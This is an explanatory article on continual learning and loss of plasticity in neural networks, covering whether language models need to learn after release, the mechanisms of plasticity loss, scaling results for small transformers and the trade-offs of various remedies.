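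*Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) adapts the method to small models. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) argues that self-distillation forgets less because the teacher's hints change the model's behaviour mainly at the steps where it was making mistakes. It also presents experimental evidence that forgetting can get worse when a new task conflicts with earlier ones.

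### Do language models need to learn after release?

Researchers disagree about how serious a limitation frozen weights are. According to Transformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" and wouldn't be solved within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

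Amodei and Douglas disagreed about how hard the problem is, which leaves open whether models need to update their weights at all. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that language models could transform the world without human-like learning.

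Current products already have several substitutes for training on new data. Claude can store notes from past conversations in a separate database, chatbots can search the web, and some models accept a million tokens or more of context. This approach can work well for facts. On the disaster questions, giving the model the right article worked slightly better than any kind of training. But the model always received the right article in that experiment, while a real system has to find it among many others each time someone asks.

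Context may work less well for habits and skills. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model can repeat the date in its context and still write about recent events as if they were in the future. Patel and Sutskever's position is strongest for abilities that are hard to write down in a note. There is less evidence about how much notes can help with those abilities, partly because tests of the two approaches differ. AI Engineer points out that the first version of CL-Bench, a benchmark for continual learning, tested stored conversations, retrieved memories and notepads, but no method that updates weights.

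Mowshowitz's claim already has some support. Transformer writes that language models have taken over software engineering with these workarounds alone. This leaves open whether the same models would be much better if they could also learn from their work.

Keeping the weights frozen also has advantages. If every conversation changed a shared model, malicious users could teach it to be racist, and even well-meaning users could gradually erase its earlier training. Google's Titans design is a possible compromise that keeps the main model frozen and adds a small memory network, which updates its own weights when it receives surprising input.

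In early 2026, Transformer described deployed models as static, with new information coming through context, notes and search. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues described them the same way. Papers from October and November 2026 still treat forgetting as an open problem, which is evidence against Douglas's prediction, although AI companies may have unpublished methods.

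## Why networks can lose the ability to learn

Long training can make a network worse at learning new tasks, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. This is a separate problem from forgetting, in which a network does badly on tasks it learned earlier. To test for loss of plasticity, we can train a network that has already had long training and a freshly initialised one on the same new task, for the same number of steps. If the older network ends up less accurate, it has lost plasticity, however well it still performs on earlier tasks.

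In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their network learned five classes, then ten, and so on. It kept training on the old classes too, so forgetting had little effect. At each stage, they compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The old network did better at first because it could build on what it had learned. After 40 classes it fell behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

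### Two thousand pairs of classes

The same group's best-known experiment uses ImageNet. In each task, a network learns to tell two classes apart, such as stop signs and school buses, from 600 training images of each. It makes 250 passes through these images, or 3,000 gradient steps, before moving on to a new pair. The pairs are chosen at random, so later tasks are no harder on average, and a steady decline in performance must come from the network.

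*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that first appeared in 2023, reports that a network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Guessing would give 50%. A linear model, which has no hidden layers, scores about 77%, so after six million steps the network's hidden layers were adding almost nothing. The linear model doesn't decline, because its only weights are output weights, which the program resets at each new task.

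The decline also appeared in a series of 800 handwritten-digit tasks, each with its own rearrangement of the pixels. Larger networks lost less accuracy. Accuracy fell across tasks even when the arrangement changed only once every million images.

A penalty on large weights kept Dohare and colleagues' ImageNet network improving over 5,000 tasks, so their conclusion that deep learning "does not work" where learning must continue was too broad. They also noted that networks may not lose the ability to learn when there are few tasks, and that a systematic study of large language models would cost too much. Later work has tested smaller language models, more gradual changes and other explanations for the decline.

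Their own remedy, *continual backpropagation*, replaces a few little-used units during ordinary training. It works as follows:

1. After each step, the program updates a utility score for every hidden unit. The score is a running average of the size of the unit's output times the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Every so often, it picks the unit with the lowest score and gives it new random incoming weights.
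3. It sets that unit's outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't disturb the network's predictions.
4. It protects the new unit from replacement for a while, because its score also starts at zero.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, this replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512. The network no longer fell behind networks trained from scratch.

### Atari games and a simulated ant

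In reinforcement learning, the data can change even when the environment doesn't, because the agent's behaviour affects what it observes. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Rainbow, an agent highly tuned for Atari games, on five games in rotation, switching every 20 million frames. On most games, it learned more slowly with each visit and reached a lower score.

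Rainbow forgot each game between visits, but forgetting alone would have left it no worse than a new agent. Abbas and colleagues therefore compared its scores on later visits with its scores on the first visit, which they used as a stand-in for an agent that starts from scratch every time. Rainbow eventually scored below that baseline.

When an agent rotated between Alien and other games, its weights changed only 20% as much on its tenth visit to Alien as on its first, even though the loss had grown. The figure was 75% for an agent that played Alien without interruption for as long. The rotating agent's gradients had almost vanished, and fewer than 1% of the units in its later layers gave a non-zero output.

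The problem was less severe when tasks were similar. When the agent rotated between versions of a single game, Abbas and colleagues found clear evidence of a reduced ability to learn in only one of three games. Each experiment had only five runs, because some took 50 days.

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated ant to walk. With a standard algorithm and constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. So an agent can lose plasticity even when its environment stays the same, although the ant's data still shifted as its behaviour changed.

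### How a unit dies

Many of these networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input. Suppose a unit has weight 1 and bias −3, so that it computes

max(0, x − 3)

If a ReLU unit learns to compute max(0, x − 3) on inputs between 4 and 6, its outputs are between 1 and 3. If the inputs then shift to between 0 and 2, x − 3 is between −3 and −1, and the output is always zero.

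The gradient for the unit's weight and bias includes the slope of the rectifier, which is zero for negative values, so gradient descent can't change either of them. It can't change the unit's outgoing weights because their gradient is proportional to the unit's output, which is also zero. The unit is *dead* on these data. It would recover if inputs above 3 returned or if earlier layers changed its inputs.

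A penalty on large weights doesn't reactivate this unit. If it shrinks the weight and bias by the same factor c, the unit computes max(0, c(x − 3)), which is still zero for every input up to 2. But shrinking does make random noise more likely to reactivate it. At c = 1, the bias has to rise by more than 1 before any input in the new range activates the unit, while at c = 0.01 a rise of just over 0.01 is enough. A method called *Shrink and Perturb* shrinks all the weights and adds a little noise.

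### Large weights, similar features and flat directions

Dead units are only one possible cause. In the digit experiment, up to a quarter of units died at one step size, but the average size of the weights also grew and the features became less varied.

Large weights can slow learning when a network normalises its features. Normalisation cancels the length of a unit's weight vector, so only the vector's direction affects the output. A step of 0.01 perpendicular to the vector turns it by about 0.6 degrees if its length is 1, but by about 0.06 degrees if its length is 10.

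Researchers often measure the variety of features by their *effective rank*, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. Two directions that contribute equally give an effective rank of 2, while a 90% to 10% split gives about 1.4. A network whose features are nearly copies of one another has fewer distinct features to combine for a new task, even if every unit is active.

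Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, argue that these problems are aspects of a single one. They study the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. In a simplified network, each gradient step multiplies the error along a direction with eigenvalue λ by

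1 − ηλ

where η is the step size. With η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the error almost disappears for λ = 1, but about 90% of it remains for λ = 0.01. If most of a new task's error lies in such flat directions, the network can't learn the task in the time available.

On the ImageNet tasks, the loss curved in many directions at the start of task 50 but in only a few by task 300. Prakash and colleagues call this *spectral collapse*. For the digit tasks, they prove that rearranging the pixels doesn't change the relevant matrix in an infinitely wide, simplified network. So the later tasks are not harder in themselves, and the flatness must come from earlier training.

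### Which of these causes the decline?

Dead units, large weights and flat directions tend to appear together, so their correlation with poor learning can't show which ones contribute to it. Changing one of them and leaving the rest of the network alone gives better evidence.

Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, compared different functions that units can apply to their input. A *leaky* unit multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, so it still gets a gradient for those values. The choice of function made little difference on ordinary shuffled data, but often a very large difference on sequences of tasks. The table gives average accuracy during training, in percent.

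| Tasks | Rectified units | Leaky units |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with rearranged pixels | 78.9 | 84.1 |
| Digits with random labels | 20.0 | 91.5 |
| Photographs with random labels | 25.8 | 98.3 |
| Pairs of ImageNet classes | 73.7 | 85.3 |

This is good evidence that blocked gradients cause much of the loss in small networks. But accuracy was highest with negative slopes between about 0.6 and 0.9 and fell above that, although few units were inactive. Lillo and Cheney attribute the fall to unstable training. Part of the reason may be that a unit with a slope of exactly 1 is linear, and a network made only of such units can't learn a curved relation.

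Increasing the variety of features was not enough by itself. When Prakash and colleagues added a loss term that rewards high effective rank, the network still lost plasticity on all four of their benchmarks. Combining this term with a penalty on large weights worked on all four.

*Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network can have highly varied features and still be unable to learn some tasks. In its example with n inputs, the features have an effective rank of n − 2, but the labels depend entirely on the directions missing from the features. With 100 inputs the rank is 98, yet the gradient is exactly zero. The example is artificial, but it shows why a high score on a measure that ignores the labels doesn't guarantee that a network will learn.

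They also tested how often each measure correctly predicts which of two saved copies of a network is more trainable. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions when the copies train for a single step.

| Measure | Slowly changing regression | Digits with rearranged pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank of features | 70 | 86 |
| Number of curved directions | 73 | 82 |
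| Share of active units | 67 | 35 |
| Strength and reliability of the gradient | 99 | 91 |

On the digits, the copy with more active units was usually the less trainable one. Effective rank did fairly well there, so the usual measures have some value. Wang and colleagues' gradient measure has an advantage because it uses the new task's labels and is close to trying out a training step. It is more useful for predicting poor trainability than for explaining it.

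### Language models from 5 to 314 million weights

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial tasks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, used real text and eight transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding embedding tables.

The models trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the sequence for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured its average loss during this training. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was new to the model every time. They chose Vietnamese because it is unlike the other languages, which limits how much earlier training can help.

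All eight models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined from the first cycle on, while the model with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. The largest model's average loss fell by more than 1.5% before it began to rise. These effects are small, and the language trained on just before the test could hide them, since English, for example, helped with Vietnamese more than Japanese did. To locate the start of the decline more precisely, the researchers added tests within each cycle, but only after languages that helped about equally.

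They then fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

Here T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of weights. Doubling a model's size makes the decline begin about 1.8 times later. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on ten times as much text, the decline begins only about 6.7 times later, so it starts earlier as a share of the training run.

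The formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compare this with a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. Models with 7 billion weights showed no consistent problem at 2 trillion, and the formula predicts none before about 9 trillion. This agreement is encouraging, but the formula is based on eight models, two of which fit it poorly. It predicts a decline after about 80 trillion tokens for 100 billion weights, but this extrapolates to a model over 300 times larger than any of those eight.

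The researchers also trained the three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these models eventually declined too. After 475 billion tokens, the model with 27 million weights had become worse at learning Vietnamese than it was at the first test. When the languages took turns, this happened after 320 billion tokens. Changing data therefore seems to speed up the decline but isn't necessary for it. However, the loss of plasticity only matters once the data change, because it concerns how well the model learns something new.

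Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that loss of plasticity is a "fundamental and extremely general property" of neural network training, but three small models are weak evidence for such a broad claim. They also compare each model with its own earlier state. A model that learns Vietnamese less well than it did before may still learn it better than an untrained model, so these results don't show a loss by the fresh-network test.

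The usual explanations, such as inactive units and growing weights, didn't explain the decline. In the model with 53 million weights, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But in the model with 12 million weights, which had the most severe decline, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. In the model with 106 million weights, the average weight got smaller for 12 cycles while learning got worse. The researchers also looked for attention heads that focus on almost nothing or spread their attention evenly over everything, but found no consistent pattern.

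### Remedies and what they cost

Since no single mechanism accounts for every case, remedies that repair different things can each work on some tasks and fail on others.

| Remedy | What it repairs | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay with layer normalisation | Growing weights and badly scaled features | Strong decay can make the model fit its data less well |
| Resetting little-used units | Dead and redundant units | Extra settings to tune |
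| Shrink and Perturb | Large weights and lack of variety | Noise disturbs useful weights too |
| Leaky units | Blocked gradients | Someone must choose the slope |
| Paired rectifiers or Fourier features | Blocked gradients | Two outputs per unit, so more weights or fewer units |
| Weight penalty with a reward for effective rank | Flat directions | Extra computation to measure the rank |

*Weight decay* shrinks the weights a little at each step, and *layer normalisation* rescales the features of each example. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation alone made loss of plasticity worse on the digits. Prakash and colleagues report that a 2024 study found normalisation highly effective when combined with a weight penalty. This fits the arithmetic above, since normalisation makes long weight vectors slow to change direction and the penalty keeps them short. But the language models in the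 scale study still declined, even with layer normalisation and a common amount of weight decay. In the ant experiment, a weight penalty made the weights so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour.

Abbas and colleagues tested paired rectifiers as a remedy on Atari. Each unit outputs both max(0, x) and max(0, −x), so one of the two is active unless x is zero. With this change, the agent still forgot each game between visits, but it matched or beat the imaginary fresh agent, even in a version with about half as many weights per layer.

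Fourier features use the sine and cosine of x instead. Their slopes, cos x and −sin x, are never both zero, so some gradient always gets through. In Lillo and Cheney's tests, they reached 96.2% on photographs with random labels but only 76.0% on pairs of ImageNet classes, well below leaky units. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) proposes a penalty for layers that stretch some signals and squash others, and analyzes how this can revive dead units.

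Results for the same remedy also differ between studies. Dohare and colleagues found that a weight penalty preserved plasticity on the ImageNet pairs and that continual backpropagation did so on CIFAR-100. Prakash and colleagues report that each remedy failed on the benchmark where it had worked in the earlier study. Both groups tuned the settings, so success probably depends on details of the network and training. In the comparison by Prakash and colleagues, only their own method worked on all four benchmarks. Another method, which controls the largest singular values of the weight matrices, worked on three but took about twice as long to train.

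### Are abrupt changes to blame?

Few real systems face 2,000 unrelated tasks with a sudden switch between each. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) tests whether sudden switches affect the loss of plasticity. A network had to memorise random labels for handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. When the labels changed abruptly, accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks.

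They then made each change gradual. The training labels shifted from the old label to an equal probability for every class, then to the new label. With two steps per change, the network still lost accuracy, though less than before. With 50 steps, its accuracy stayed nearly perfect throughout the experiment.

The fading itself may have helped, since it gives every image the same target halfway through each change, so the network has to unlearn its old labels before it gets new ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and Mou also preserved plasticity without fading on two artificial language tasks, by replacing a growing share of the old examples with new ones.

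They also offer a proof that gradient descent can follow a slowly changing task from one good solution to the next. The proof assumes that each new loss function is a slightly stretched or rotated copy of the last, so an equally good solution always exists nearby. Real changes in a task don't guarantee this.

The objection is right about severity, since the most dramatic collapses in image classification come from abrupt, artificial changes. But it doesn't explain why the ant's performance collapsed at constant friction, or why the language models declined on a constant data mixture.

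The number of changes matters too. A model updated once a month would take 167 years to reach 2,000 updates, while a small network that learns continuously from a sensor could reach that number much sooner. The model in *TiC-LM* still predicted new web text well after 113 monthly updates, although that study didn't test for plasticity. For a model of its size, the formula from the scale study predicts a decline only after about ten times as much text.
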